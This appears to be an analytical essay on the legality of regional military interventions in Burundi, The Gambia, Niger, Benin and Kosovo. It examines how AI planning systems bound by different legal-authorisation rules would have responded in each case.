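On 29 January 2016 the PSC met again, this time at the level of heads of state. The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communique* (2016) noted Burundi's refusal and recorded the decision against deploying MAPROBU because sending the force would be "premature". The full Assembly, which met over the next two days, sent a delegation of leaders to consult the government and other Burundians. Its resolution on Burundi, in the African Union's *Decision on the Activities of the Peace and Security Council*, did not mention MAPROBU or Article 4(h).

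The PSC formally decided not to deploy the force. The Assembly's published decision neither approved nor rejected an intervention under Article 4(h). Accounts of the episode often credit the wider summit with stopping the force, which is a fair description of the politics. Burundi's government thanked the summit for its "wise decision", and Bouka (2016) writes in *Missing the Target* that African heads of state shelved the plan and called for Burundi's approval. But an AI system that recorded a rejection by the Assembly would have been wrong about the competent body for a second time, and might have given too little weight to a new recommendation if the violence had worsened.

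The confusion continued after the summit. The PSC had limited the delegation's discussions to political dialogue, but on 4 February the Commission announced that the discussions would also cover MAPROBU. After the visit, President Jacob Zuma of South Africa and the Commission issued contradictory communiqués. An AI system would have needed to rank these documents by the authority of whoever issued them, because the newest was not necessarily the most authoritative.

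### What each rule would have done

A permission rule that accepted any AU approval would have let the AI system plan a forced entry from 17 December until 29 January, even though the decision it relied on did not permit one. If the rule had required a vote of the Assembly under Article 4(h), the system would have refused to plan one during that period. It could still have helped prepare a mission that depended on Burundi's consent, since the PSC could authorize one.

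A condition rule that also required Burundi's consent or Security Council authorization would have blocked a forced entry even if the system had misread the December communiqué, because Burundi refused and the Security Council never authorized the force. This protection against misreading is an advantage, since the AU's own member governments had trouble following what they had agreed to.

If Burundi had descended into genocide and the Assembly had voted to send troops, the condition rule would have kept the system from helping until the Security Council agreed. The Council was badly divided. It took until July 2016 to authorize up to 228 police officers, with four members abstaining, and Burundi rejected even those. Many of the people who wrote Article 4(h) with Rwanda in mind would have found it intolerable to wait for the Council during mass killings.

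An evidence rule would probably also have led the system to refuse. It could have treated the December communiqué as a serious warning from Burundi's neighbours, then weighed it against Burundi's refusal, the lack of an Assembly vote and the request for a Chapter VII resolution. But it would also have had to judge how bad the violence was, and the evidence was disputed. Two days before the summit, Amnesty International published satellite images that it said showed probable mass graves. Burundi's government replied that the images showed disturbed earth in farming areas. A government that wanted to intervene could have given its AI system the images without the reply.

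## The Gambia, 2017: regional force with Security Council support but no authorization

A year after the African Union decided against sending troops to Burundi, ECOWAS sent about 7,000 into The Gambia. The legal case was much stronger this time. A newly elected president asked for help, and neighbouring states, the AU and all fifteen members of the UN Security Council recognized him. But the Council did not authorize force, the new president controlled no territory, and ECOWAS had threatened to act a month before he could request intervention.

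### From the election to the ultimatum

Yahya Jammeh had ruled The Gambia since a coup in 1994. On 1 December 2016 he lost a presidential election to Adama Barrow by about 208,000 votes to 228,000. He conceded the next day but rejected the result on 9 December. Four days later, soldiers took over the electoral commission.

On 17 December the ECOWAS heads of state met in Abuja and decided to "take all necessary measures to strictly enforce the results". In diplomatic language, "all necessary measures" usually means permission to use force (Svicevic 2018, *Military Intervention in the Gambia*). The AU's Peace and Security Council had used similar words five days earlier. ECOWAS also asked the AU and the UN to endorse all its decisions on The Gambia.

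The UN Security Council welcomed the summit's decisions in a presidential statement on 21 December. Two days later the president of the ECOWAS Commission announced that Senegal would lead any intervention and that a standby force was on alert, according to Birath (2024), in *How Africa Shapes International Law*. On 13 January the AU declared that it would stop recognizing Jammeh as president on 19 January, when his term ended. On 17 January ECOWAS gave him an ultimatum to leave by the 19th.

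Jammeh had little chance of winning a war. Paul Williams compares the two sides' forces in *A New African Model of Coercion* (Global Observatory, 2017). Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal supplied ECOWAS's 7,000 troops, along with aircraft and ships. Estimates of The Gambia's active armed forces ranged from 800 to 1,000, and about 350 Gambian soldiers were abroad on UN peacekeeping missions. ECOWAS worried more about the presidential guard and mercenaries.

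### 19 January, hour by hour

These times are in GMT, which both Dakar and the Gambian capital, Banjul, use:

- **Midnight.** The first ECOWAS deadline expired. ECOWAS extended it to midday, and then to 4 pm.
- **4 pm.** Barrow took the oath of office in the Gambian embassy in Dakar, the capital of Senegal. He appealed to ECOWAS, the AU and the UN for help.
- **6.10 pm.** The Security Council met in New York. It adopted Resolution 2337 by fifteen votes to none, and the meeting ended half an hour later.
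- **Shortly afterwards.** ECOWAS troops entered The Gambia.

The last entry follows Williams, and most other accounts agree with him. But in a reply to a reader of *Crisis in The Gambia*, Helal (2017) cites news reports that Senegalese troops had crossed in the early hours of the 19th. If those reports were right, the first soldiers entered before Barrow became president, so his invitation could not have covered them when they crossed.

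ECOWAS soon halted the advance to let mediators try again. They reached a deal with Jammeh on 20 or 21 January (accounts differ), and he left the country on the 21st. There had been only minor clashes.

### The text of Resolution 2337

The resolution gives Barrow strong political support. Its most important paragraphs do the following:

- Paragraph 2 endorses the decisions of ECOWAS and the AU to recognize Barrow as president.
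- Paragraph 3 calls on countries in the region to cooperate with him "to realize the transition of power".
- Paragraph 4 welcomes the ECOWAS decisions of 17 December, which included the phrase "all necessary measures".
- Paragraph 6 expresses full support for ECOWAS in its commitment to ensure respect for the election result, "by political means first".

The resolution does not mention Chapter VII, find a threat to international peace or authorize any action. According to Nussberger's *The Post-Election Crisis in The Gambia*, an earlier draft supported the ECOWAS commitment to take all necessary means, but the drafters apparently weakened that wording to meet Russian objections.

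The UN Security Council's press release, *Security Endorses Recognition by African Union, Regional States, of Adama Barrow* (2017), calls Barrow "President-elect" in its headline, but paragraph 2 of the resolution refers to recognizing him as "President". A system that read only a summary could have missed this difference, which matters because a president may be able to invite foreign troops and a president-elect cannot.

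Several members explained their votes at the meeting (UN Security Council, *Peace consolidation in West Africa*, 2017). Bolivia did not think the situation yet threatened international peace, and said nobody should read the resolution as support for the use of force, which would need a specific resolution. Egypt said the text did not endorse automatic enforcement, which required the Council's "clear and unquestioned authorization" under Chapter VIII. Uruguay went further, saying any authorization had to be "express, affirmative and prior". Russia stressed peaceful means.

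Uruguay and Bolivia also complained that the process was rushed. Senegal had circulated the draft on Tuesday evening, two days before the vote, and the members never negotiated it face to face.

### Did the Council authorize force by implication?

The argument for implied authorization starts from paragraphs 4 and 6. The Council knew that ECOWAS had threatened force and had troops on the border, and it welcomed the decision behind the threat. The phrase "political means first" also suggests that other means might follow. Svicevic finds this argument plausible but thinks Barrow's invitation is a better legal basis.

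The drafting history is strong evidence that the resolution did not authorize force. The drafters removed the words that would have supported force, and three members said at the vote that the resolution did not authorize it. The case for retroactive authorization is also weak. Security Council Report's *The Gambia* (2017) records that the Council was briefed again on 25 January, but Svicevic notes that the Council passed no further resolution on the crisis.

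Nussberger calls the Council's position a "non-prohibitive non-authorization". In his view, the Council deliberately left states free to rely on another legal basis, and strengthened that basis by settling who was president. He cites Russia's deputy ambassador, who said that Barrow could request military help if diplomacy failed, and his British counterpart, who said that Barrow was "perfectly entitled" to ask for assistance. This reading fits the evidence better than implied authorization does, but it makes the operation's legality depend on Barrow's invitation.

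Birath argues more broadly that the Council has repeatedly praised ECOWAS operations, that other states have rarely objected, and that this silence amounts to acceptance of a new rule, at least in West Africa. The Gambia is an awkward example, because Uruguay and Egypt restated the old rule on authorization at the vote. But neither denied that Barrow could invite troops, so her argument is stronger if limited to invitations from elected leaders.

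### A president with no territory

When Barrow took office, he was in another country and had never governed The Gambia. He clearly failed the traditional test of a government, which is effective control of its territory. Catherine Drummond writes in the ILA Reporter (2017) that Jammeh's government controlled the country. Earlier cases also give Barrow little support, because the presidents restored in them had already governed. Kabbah had governed Sierra Leone before a coup removed him, and Jean-Bertrand Aristide had governed Haiti before a US-led force restored him in 1994. Williams knows of no earlier case in which foreign troops installed an elected president who had not governed for a significant period. Helal calls the right of such a "president-in-exile" to invite an intervention "at best, questionable".

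Nussberger replies that Jammeh's control was doubtful too, since the army chief had said his troops would stay out of the dispute and the navy had sided with Barrow. Christian Pippan, in *Collectively enforcing the results of democratic elections in Africa* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2017), concedes that Barrow lacked control but argues that collective recognition made up for it. Recognizing a government that controls nothing would normally be unlawful interference in a state's affairs, but ECOWAS, the AU and a unanimous Security Council all recognized Barrow. Pippan concludes that the operation was most likely lawful.

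Pippan's argument is persuasive for The Gambia, but it could become circular elsewhere. ECOWAS helped decide who was president and then relied on that president's consent to send its own troops. An organization that wanted to remove a government could recognize a friendly exile as president and then intervene at his invitation. The Gambia was different because there was evidence for Barrow's claim that didn't depend on ECOWAS. The electoral commission had declared him the winner, Jammeh had conceded on live television, and states from outside the region agreed.

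Some constitutional questions remained unresolved even in this case. Jammeh had challenged the result in court, and on 18 January parliament tried to extend his term by three months. The Council condemned the attempt without explaining why parliament lacked the power to extend the term. Nussberger asks whether a country's elected representatives or the international community should have final authority over its constitution.

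It is also unclear what Barrow requested. Senegal, which was about to lead the intervention, told the Council that he had appealed that day for help to "ensure respect for the sovereign will" of the Gambian people. The quoted words do not mention troops. Svicevic treats the appeal as an explicit request for enforcement action, while Nussberger thinks it uncertain whether and when Barrow asked for military help. The mission's stated purpose also raises doubt about whether it relied on his invitation as president. On 18 January Ghana's president said that it was meant to facilitate Barrow's inauguration, which would have required it to act before he took office.

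Some writers thought the operation unlawful but justified. Nussberger quotes the legal scholar Hallo de Wolf, who feared that it would join the "unfortunate category of illegal, yet legitimate interventions" and that nobody would care about the law "as long as the bad guy was displaced". Nussberger answers that governments did care, because they tried to establish who could consent to the intervention. The available facts support Nussberger for the period after Barrow's inauguration, provided that Barrow did ask for troops. Either way, an AI system should not treat "illegal, yet legitimate" as permission, since governments that start wars usually think them legitimate.

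### Consent through ECOWAS treaties

The Gambia belonged to ECOWAS, so it might have consented to intervention in advance through the organization's treaties. The 1999 ECOWAS protocol on conflict prevention allows intervention when someone overthrows or tries to overthrow an elected government. But Svicevic doubts that this is enough, because of Articles 53 and 103 of the UN Charter.

The other treaties fit the case poorly. Jammeh had signed the ECOWAS protocol on democracy, which requires losing candidates to concede, but its penalties are limited to sanctions and suspension. The mutual defence protocol requires a written request and does not cover a purely internal crisis. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Legality of Military Intervention in The Gambia* suggests that the AU's amendment on threats to "legitimate order" might have applied if it had been in force. In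 his conclusion, Svicevic nevertheless lists treaty consent among the best available grounds, which seems inconsistent with these findings.

ECOWAS's conduct also weakens the treaty argument, because if the treaties had been enough, it could have intervened on 17 December. Niyo (2025), in *More Stick and Less Carrot*, notes that it intervened only after Barrow had consented, and takes this as support for the view that a treaty needs fresh confirmation from the government.

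### The threat in December

The Charter's ban on force also covers threats. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would be illegal. Helal applies this test to the decision of 17 December and to the troops ECOWAS then mobilized. Enforcing an election result is not a lawful ground for using force, so he concludes that the threat was a problem even if Barrow's later invitation made the entry lawful. He also notes that the Security Council appears to have endorsed the threat by welcoming the summit's decisions. *Intervening for Democracy*, a law journal article on the crisis, concludes that both the threat and the use of force broke the Charter.

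Jammeh made the same complaint at the time. In his New Year address he called the planned intervention "totally illegal", as TheNigeriaLawyer reported.

Pippan defends the threat by arguing that threats can often be judged only in retrospect. In December, ECOWAS was threatening to act on 19 January, and it may have expected to have either the Council's authorization or an invitation from Barrow by then. Pippan infers this from its request for UN endorsement, but he admits that he is partly speculating, and the communiqué's promise to enforce the result did not depend on an invitation. His approach would also let a government threaten its neighbour without a legal basis, in the hope of finding one later. Nussberger, who defends the intervention after the inauguration, accepts that his argument does not settle whether the earlier threat was lawful.

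### What an AI planning system could have done

Suppose the Senegalese army had asked an AI system to plan and direct the entry into The Gambia. The answer would have depended on the rule and on the time:

| | Permission rule | Condition rule | Evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December | Help | Refuse | Probably refuse |
| Noon, 19 January | Help, unless it applied the extended deadline | Refuse | Probably refuse |
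| After the vote | Help | Depends on how it defines a government | Probably help |

Under the permission rule, a single phrase in the ECOWAS communiqué would have been enough to permit the system's planning from the first day. Little would have limited those plans, since neither ECOWAS nor the AU initially published details of a mission. By noon on 19 January, the system would also have had to track a deadline that ECOWAS was changing during the day.

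Under the condition rule, the system would have found neither Council authorization nor valid consent at noon on 19 January. The AU had stopped recognizing Jammeh and Barrow had not yet taken the oath, so The Gambia's neighbours would not have accepted consent from anyone. The Security Council's vote later that day did not authorize force, which left Barrow's consent as the only possible basis for intervention. A system that required effective control would have rejected his consent, while one that required recognition would have accepted it. A sensible version would require recognition from outside the organization seeking to intervene. On 19 January this would have meant waiting about two hours, from Barrow's oath to the vote in New York. The system would also have needed Barrow's request itself rather than Senegal's description of it.

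The evidence rule would probably have led to the same conclusion by the evening. But a system that gave real weight to "political means first" might have advised waiting, because mediation was not finished. ECOWAS halted its own troops for that reason within hours of the crossing.

The condition rule is harder to apply to preparation. An army can't assemble 7,000 troops in the two hours between an oath and a vote, so a system that refused to plan before the invitation would have made the invitation almost useless. A designer could allow contingency planning and block only the order to cross the border until the invitation arrived. The system would then have helped build the force that made the December threat credible, and Pippan thinks it highly unlikely that Jammeh would have left without that pressure. A stricter design would let the system draft plans but not help move troops to the border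 until a valid invitation arrived. That might have worked for Senegal, which surrounds The Gambia on land, but Jammeh would have had more time to organize his guard.

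## Niger 2023 and Benin 2025: one organization, two outcomes

Six years after intervening in The Gambia, ECOWAS threatened to use force in Niger, where soldiers had overthrown the elected president, but it never did. In December 2025 soldiers tried to overthrow the president of Benin, and Nigerian jets struck them the same day, probably before ECOWAS had decided anything. Both cases fell under the same treaty article.

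### How ECOWAS decides on force

The procedure comes from ECOWAS's *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention, Management, Resolution, Peace-Keeping* (1999). The highest body is the Authority, the summit of all the heads of state. It delegates decisions on peace and security to a nine-member Mediation and Security Council (MSC). The Authority elects seven of the members for two years, and its current and previous chairs take the other two seats. The MSC also meets at the level of ministers and ambassadors, but only the heads of state make final decisions on missions.

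The MSC can meet when six members are present, and it decides by a two-thirds vote of those present. Four presidents can therefore authorize a military intervention, in an organization that had fifteen members in 2023 and has twelve today. The voting articles allow the state that wants to send troops to be one of the four. Hartmann and Striebinger note in *Writing the Script* (2015) that the MSC can decide to intervene against the will of the target country.

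Article 25 lists the situations in which ECOWAS can act:

- (a) aggression or conflict in a member state, or the threat of it;
- (b) conflict between member states;
- (c) internal conflict that threatens a humanitarian disaster or seriously threatens peace in the region;
- (d) serious and massive violations of human rights and the rule of law;
- (e) the overthrow, or attempted overthrow, of a democratically elected government;
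- (f) any other situation the MSC decides on.

The list hardly limits the MSC because of the last item. An AI system that checked whether a trigger applied would find that the MSC can create one by its own decision.

In an emergency, Article 27 lets the Executive Secretary, who ran the ECOWAS secretariat, take "all necessary and urgent measures" in consultation with the Authority's chair. The Mediation and Security Council then chooses among options that range from mediation to troops and issues a mandate. The protocol does not require UN Security Council authorization. Article 52 only requires ECOWAS to "inform" the UN of a military intervention, which De Wet thinks shows that ECOWAS expected to intervene without prior authorization. But she found that the recognized government had consented to every ECOWAS operation she examined.

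### Niger: a threat without an attack

On 26 July 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the head of Niger's presidential guard, seized power and put President Mohamed Bazoum under house arrest. On 30 July ECOWAS imposed sanctions and gave the junta a week to reinstate Bazoum. If the junta refused, ECOWAS said it would "take all measures necessary to restore constitutional order" (quoted in Niyo), which could include force. ECOWAS also told its defence chiefs to meet immediately.

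*Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent* (2023) traces the next two weeks. On 1 August Mali and Burkina Faso, both under military rule, warned that they would consider an intervention in Niger a "declaration of war" against them. Both were still ECOWAS members, so an intervention risked war between members of the organization. After the deadline passed, ECOWAS announced a standby force on 10 August and repeated that it might use force as a last resort. The African Union's Peace and Security Council suspended Niger later that month, but it only took note of the ECOWAS force and asked for a study of what deploying it would mean.

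The force never entered Niger. Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, chaired ECOWAS at the time, and his efforts to dislodge the junta "floundered amid domestic and regional divisions", Obasi writes in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria*.

An invasion might have been legal because Bazoum had appealed for international help. His claim to speak for the state was in one respect better than Barrow's in The Gambia, since he had already governed, and the UN Security Council's members called his government "legitimate" two days after the coup. But he was a prisoner, and Niyo points out that his invitation would count only if recognition mattered more than control.

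The other possible basis was the 1999 protocol, which Niger had ratified. *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent* argues for it in more detail than the African Union's defenders usually do for Article 4(h). Consent to a treaty belongs to the state, so it survives a change of government. The Democratic Republic of Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops informally because it had given that consent informally, but a state that consented by treaty has to withdraw as the treaty specifies. As with Article 4(h), requiring fresh consent would also defeat the clause, because no junta would invite troops coming to remove it.

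That last point is strong, and Niyo also suggests restricting a junta's power to revoke consent, at least for a time. The article's weak point is its claim that the ban on force is not a peremptory rule, which Niyo and most other lawyers reject. Practice doesn't support the claim either. ECOWAS waited for Barrow in 2017, and in 2023 it made a threat that it did not carry out, which is little evidence of what other states would have accepted.

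### What leaving does to consent

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which had formed the Alliance of Sahel States, left ECOWAS in January 2025, a year after announcing the decision. Article 56 of the protocol requires a year's written notice and keeps a departing state bound in the meantime. So if treaty consent is enough on its own, ECOWAS could still have relied on Niger's consent throughout 2024.

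ECOWAS can no longer authorize force in Niger as an intervention in a member state, and sending troops there would now be an attack on an outsider. The protocol binds member states, and ECOWAS no longer treats Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso as members, though a lawyer might argue that they had to give separate notice under the protocol. In December 2025, ECOWAS admitted the three to its anti-money-laundering body as "Non-ECOWAS members" (ECOWAS, *Final Communique*, 2025). By July 2026, it was negotiating with them as a bloc through a chief negotiator whose mandate runs to December 2026 (ECOWAS, *Final Communique*, 2026).

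The governments most likely to face an intervention have the most reason to leave the treaty, so their consent is the least durable. The year's notice gives ECOWAS some time to act, but an AI system would need a record of the date each state's membership ended. The three states still belong to the African Union, and Article 4(h) of its Constitutive Act allows intervention over atrocities but not coups.

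### Benin: requests, air strikes and then a statement

Before dawn on Sunday 7 December 2025, soldiers tried to seize President Patrice Talon at his residence in Cotonou. Benin's government later said, in a statement reported by ThePrint, that the mutineers clashed with the Republican Guard and then held the state television station for a while. It said loyal soldiers drove them out and surrounded them at the Togbin military base, where air strikes hit them. While they held the station, the mutineers announced that they had removed Talon. DW's *Benin* (2025) reports that government spokesmen quickly insisted the coup had failed.

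*President Tinubu Commends Nigeria's Armed Forces for Protecting Democracy in Benin Republic* (2025), from Nigeria's State House, gives the fullest account of the request. Benin's foreign ministry sent a diplomatic note asking for immediate air support "in view of the urgency and seriousness of the situation". Tinubu first ordered fighter jets to take over Benin's airspace and help dislodge the plotters from the television station and the camp. Benin also asked for ground troops, "strictly for missions approved by the Beninese Command authority", which arrived by the end of the day.

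ECOWAS announced its own deployment that day in its *Statement on the Republic of Benin* (2025). The statement cites Article 25(e) and reports "consultation among members of the Mediation and Security Council", but mentions no vote. It reports that the Authority's chair ordered the deployment of troops from Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana to support Benin's government and army. TheNigeriaLawyer's *ECOWAS Deploys Standby Force to Benin Following Thwarted Coup* places the decision hours after Benin's government declared the coup foiled, and RANE's *Benin's Foiled Coup Signals Strengthening Franco-Nigerian Coordination in West Africa* (2025) places it in the evening.

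Benin's request therefore probably came first, followed by the strikes and then the statement. Neither the State House nor ECOWAS gave an hour, however, and the presidents may have agreed by telephone before the jets took off. But the State House attributed the strikes to Benin's requests and Tinubu's orders, and did not mention an ECOWAS order. Nigeria's constitution requires the Senate's consent to combat missions abroad, and allAfrica's *Coup* reports that the Senate heard Tinubu's letter asking for it on Tuesday, after both the strikes and the statement.

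The operation began as a Nigerian one at Benin's request, but within a week it was, on paper, an ECOWAS one. An air force spokesman told AFP on Sunday that it followed "the ECOWAS Standby Force mandate", as quoted by Gulf News. If the strikes came first, that mandate did not yet exist. At their summit a week later, the ECOWAS leaders applauded "elements of the ECOWAS Standby Force" for helping to halt the coup. Jamestown's *Benin Coup Plot Tests Cross-Border Counterterrorism Readiness* credits Nigerian air support and says the outcome did not require foreign ground troops.

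The consultation is also hard to reconcile with the protocol. Article 9 provides for a vote, and Article 27 gives the emergency power to the Executive Secretary, not the chair. (Whether an AI system could verify such a statement, and how it should interpret "consultation", are separate problems.) The leaders may have noticed the gap. At the December summit, they asked the ECOWAS Commission to propose rules for the standby force and a "consultative framework" for emergencies such as coups. The communiqué of their July 2026 summit mentions neither.

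None of this made the strikes illegal. Talon's government was recognized, still had the army's support and asked for help in writing. An opinion piece, TheCable's *Benin coup*, correctly defends the strikes as intervention by invitation, and the invitation would have been enough without ECOWAS. A commentator in Arise News' *Omole* went much further, combining the 1981 defence protocol with the 1999 protocol to argue that a coup in Benin was legally an attack on Nigeria and that Tinubu therefore did not need the legislature's approval. On that theory, any mutiny in West Africa would count as an armed attack on every ECOWAS member, of which there were fifteen and are now twelve.

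Article 25(e) justifies intervention in Benin less clearly than the government's invitation does, because it protects only a "democratically elected" government. According to The Soufan Center's *Putschists in West Africa* (2025), Talon had packed the Constitutional Court with loyalists, who barred the main opposition party from the 2026 presidential election. A government can invite foreign troops without being a good democracy, but the quality of its democracy matters under Article 25(e). Some of the ECOWAS presidents who decide whether the article applies came through flawed elections themselves, which may influence their decision.

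Soldiers had also taken power in Guinea-Bissau about ten days before the coup attempt in Benin. ECOWAS already had a stabilization force in the country, and its presidents held an emergency meeting of the Mediation and Security Council on 27 November, but The Soufan Center notes that they sent no standby force against the soldiers. Some analysts suspected the incumbent president of staging the takeover himself. The trigger in Article 25(e) was the same as in Benin, so an AI system should not treat the lack of an ECOWAS deployment as a legal finding.

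### The three rules in Niger and Benin

Suppose Nigeria's armed forces had used the same AI planning system in both crises.

Under a permission rule, the system would have helped plan an invasion of Niger from 10 August 2023, and perhaps from the ultimatum on 30 July. It would have kept helping after the presidents had lost interest, unless ECOWAS had formally withdrawn its approval or the designer had given approvals an expiry date. In Benin, it would have refused to direct the air strikes if the jets flew before ECOWAS acted, and the coup was over by the time the approval arrived. The rule would have supported the Niger operation, which had a doubtful legal basis, and blocked the Benin strikes, which had a good one. International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025) records that France gave Benin intelligence help, but the rule would not have let the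 system assist France, because ECOWAS's statement named only its own four contributors.

Under a condition rule, the answer on Niger depends on what the designer accepts as consent. If ratifying the protocol is enough, every ECOWAS member has consented and the second check never blocks an intervention. If the system requires new consent from a government in control, it refuses to help. Under the recognition test that worked for The Gambia, Bazoum's appeal might have passed if he had clearly asked for troops, because he was still widely recognized. The system could then have helped start a war with three armies. That war might have been both lawful and disastrous, and none of the three rules is designed to detect that.

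In Benin, a system following the condition rule would have refused to help with the strikes despite the written request, because the regional approval was missing. A designer could add a grace period, so that the system helps at the host government's request and stops if the regional organization has not confirmed the operation within a day. This would be safer than the ratify-later plan in the 1962 Cuba memorandum, since the host has already consented. A simpler rule would drop the regional requirement when a government that plainly controls its country asks for help, and keep it for cases like Bazoum's. But to apply that rule in Benin, someone would have had to establish that Talon was in control the same morning that soldiers announced his removal on television.

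An evidence rule would probably have got both cases right. For Niger, the system would have weighed ECOWAS's threat against the African Union's hesitation, an imprisoned president, two members ready to fight and the lack of Security Council authorization. For Benin, it could have helped once the diplomatic note arrived and treated the later ECOWAS statement as confirmation. At first, though, much of its information would have come through the Nigerian government, which was not neutral. Obasi lists Nigeria's interests in Benin as a new trade agreement, cooperation against jihadist groups and a chance to regain some of the prestige Tinubu had lost over Niger.

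## Kosovo, 1999: NATO acts against a state outside the alliance

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia without UN Security Council authorization, to stop Serbian forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Yugoslavia had never joined NATO, whereas Burundi, The Gambia, Niger and Benin all belonged to the organizations that threatened or used force on their territory, so each had at least signed the relevant treaties.

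### How NATO decides

Every NATO member has a seat on the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body. NATO (2023) says it decides by consensus, without voting. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2004) explains that this differs from unanimity because a government can let a war go ahead without voting for it, and must object explicitly to stop it.

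Under the "silence procedure", the Secretary General sets a deadline for objections, and the proposal passes if no government sends a formal letter opposing it. A reluctant government can avoid endorsing a decision or opposing it alone. *To Protect the Pledge* adds that an ally can raise concerns anonymously. An AI system reading a published NATO decision may not be able to tell whether every ally wanted it or some kept quiet.

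The allies can also move a decision to a different NATO body. In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the United States asked NATO to plan for Turkey's defence, and France, Germany and Belgium objected in writing. The request then went to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat. Germany and Belgium dropped their objections, and the committee approved the request. A system that checked only for "a NATO decision" would not have detected that the allies had bypassed France.

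NATO's consensus rule is a practice that the North Atlantic Treaty does not mention. The Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI, 2024) reports that some US senators proposed abolishing the rule after the dispute over Iraq. A designer who built the rule into an AI system would have to watch for changes to it.

The Council has to explicitly authorize each major step of a military operation. Under the procedure NATO describes, it issues one directive to begin formal planning and another to carry out the approved plan. These directives give an AI system a much clearer document to look for than the "consultation" ECOWAS reported over Benin.

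### What the North Atlantic Treaty covers

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits members to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Article 4 lets a member call for consultations when it believes it is threatened. Neither gives NATO any power over an outsider that has not attacked a member, and a treaty cannot bind a state that never joined it. Yugoslavia had not agreed to any provision like Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, which lets the Union intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity.

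In *The Kosovo Report* (2000), the Independent International Commission on Kosovo, an expert panel supported by Sweden's prime minister, found no convincing legal ground in NATO's treaty for using force beyond the defence of members.

Whether NATO falls under Chapter VIII depends on how broadly one reads the UN Charter. Zelesco Barretto (2018), in *Organizações internacionais regionais e manutenção da paz*, sets out the main positions. Bruno Simma excludes NATO, while Petit would require express recognition by the UN. Yoram Dinstein reads the Charter broadly enough to cover even a treaty with no institution. In 1999 the Rio Group of Latin American states accused NATO of violating Articles 53 and 54, an accusation that only makes sense if NATO is a regional organization.

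Whether NATO is a regional organization makes little difference to the legality of the bombing. If it is, Article 53 required the Security Council's authorization. If it isn't, its members were nineteen states using force together without that authorization or Yugoslavia's consent, and none of them claimed self-defence.

### From the first resolution to the bombing

Kosovo had an ethnic Albanian majority and had autonomy within Serbia until the Serbian authorities removed it around 1990. By early 1998 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an Albanian guerrilla group, was fighting Serbian forces, which also attacked civilians. Franchini and Tzanakopoulos trace the Security Council's response in *The Kosovo Crisis*. In March, the Council imposed an arms embargo through Resolution 1160. On 23 September, in Resolution 1199, it declared the situation a threat to peace, demanded a ceasefire and warned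 of an "impending humanitarian catastrophe". In both resolutions, the Council said it would consider further measures if the parties did not comply. Neither resolution authorized force, and Russia said so when the Council adopted Resolution 1199.

NATO issued an "activation warning" the next day and an "activation order" on 13 October, threatening air strikes unless Yugoslavia withdrew its security forces within 96 hours. President Slobodan Milošević then agreed to withdraw them and admit international monitors. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 1203, with Russia and China abstaining. China said the resolution did not authorize the use or threat of force. In *NATO, the UN and the Use of Force* (1999), Bruno Simma concluded that the October threat breached the Charter. Helal later made a similar argument about ECOWAS's threat against The Gambia.

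The deal reduced the violence for a while, but KLA units moved into positions that Serbian troops had left, and the troops came back. On 15 January 1999 Yugoslav forces killed 45 people in the village of Račak. Talks at Rambouillet, in France, collapsed when the Yugoslav delegation refused to sign the proposed agreement. NATO began bombing on 24 March.

The allies had looked for UN backing but submitted no resolution, because Russia had signalled that it would veto one. They could have turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Independent International Commission on Kosovo thinks they avoided it because they were unlikely to win the required two-thirds majority. It also criticizes them for relying on a predicted veto instead of making every effort to reach agreement. Their prediction was reasonable, but if the Assembly would also have refused, they lacked wider support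 as well as Russia's consent.

On 26 March, Russia, Belarus and India asked the Security Council to demand an immediate end to the bombing. Russia, China and Namibia voted in favour, and the other twelve members voted against (UN, 1999). NATO continued bombing until 10 June, after Milošević had accepted a peace plan. That day, the Security Council passed Resolution 1244, which authorized an international force and a UN administration for Kosovo but neither condemned nor approved the NATO campaign.

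Some lawyers see Resolution 1244 as approval after the fact, because the Security Council built on the results of the war. Simma replies, in a passage quoted by Franchini and Tzanakopoulos, that the Council often has to work with situations that illegal acts have created. The Commission objects on practical grounds to reading permission into the earlier resolutions, because if a resolution calling a crisis a threat to peace can later justify a war, permanent members will have more reason to veto such resolutions.

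### The allies' legal arguments

The allies agreed on the operation but not on what made it legal:

- The United Kingdom argued that states may use force, in extreme circumstances, to avert a humanitarian catastrophe, even without the Security Council's express authorization.
- Belgium told the International Court of Justice that the Council's resolutions were an "unchallengeable basis" for intervention. It added arguments from humanitarian intervention and necessity, and cited the West African operations in Liberia and Sierra Leone as precedents.
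- France relied on the Council's resolutions, although in 1998 it had said several times that force would need authorization.
- Germany pointed to an acute humanitarian emergency and insisted that the decision "must not become a precedent".
- The United States told the court that "a number of factors" justified the campaign, but did not explain how they made it legal.

Greece took no part in the strikes and repeatedly asked NATO to stop them. It openly considered using its veto but never did.

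Michael Matheson, a former State Department legal adviser, later explained that the American vagueness was deliberate. The United States and many of its allies did not accept humanitarian intervention as a legal doctrine. A list of factors let them act together without creating a rule that others might misuse.

NATO's Secretary General, George Robertson, reported in 2000 that the North Atlantic Council had agreed "a sufficient legal basis existed". He listed the factors it had considered:

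- Yugoslavia's failure to comply with UN resolutions;
- the UN Secretary-General's warnings of a humanitarian disaster;
- the risk of that disaster, given Yugoslavia's failure to seek a peaceful solution;
- the small chance of another Security Council resolution;
- the threat to regional peace.

None of these is an accepted exception to the ban on force. An AI system would have found a NATO statement that the war was legal, but no legal rule to check it against.

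### What agreement among nineteen governments adds

According to the Congressional Research Service, the allies decided that the consent of nineteen governments gave the war "a measure of political legitimacy". This view has some merit, because any of those governments could have blocked the war. The campaign therefore had to satisfy governments with different interests, electorates and views of military power, and officials who took part recalled that reaching consensus mattered more than acting quickly.

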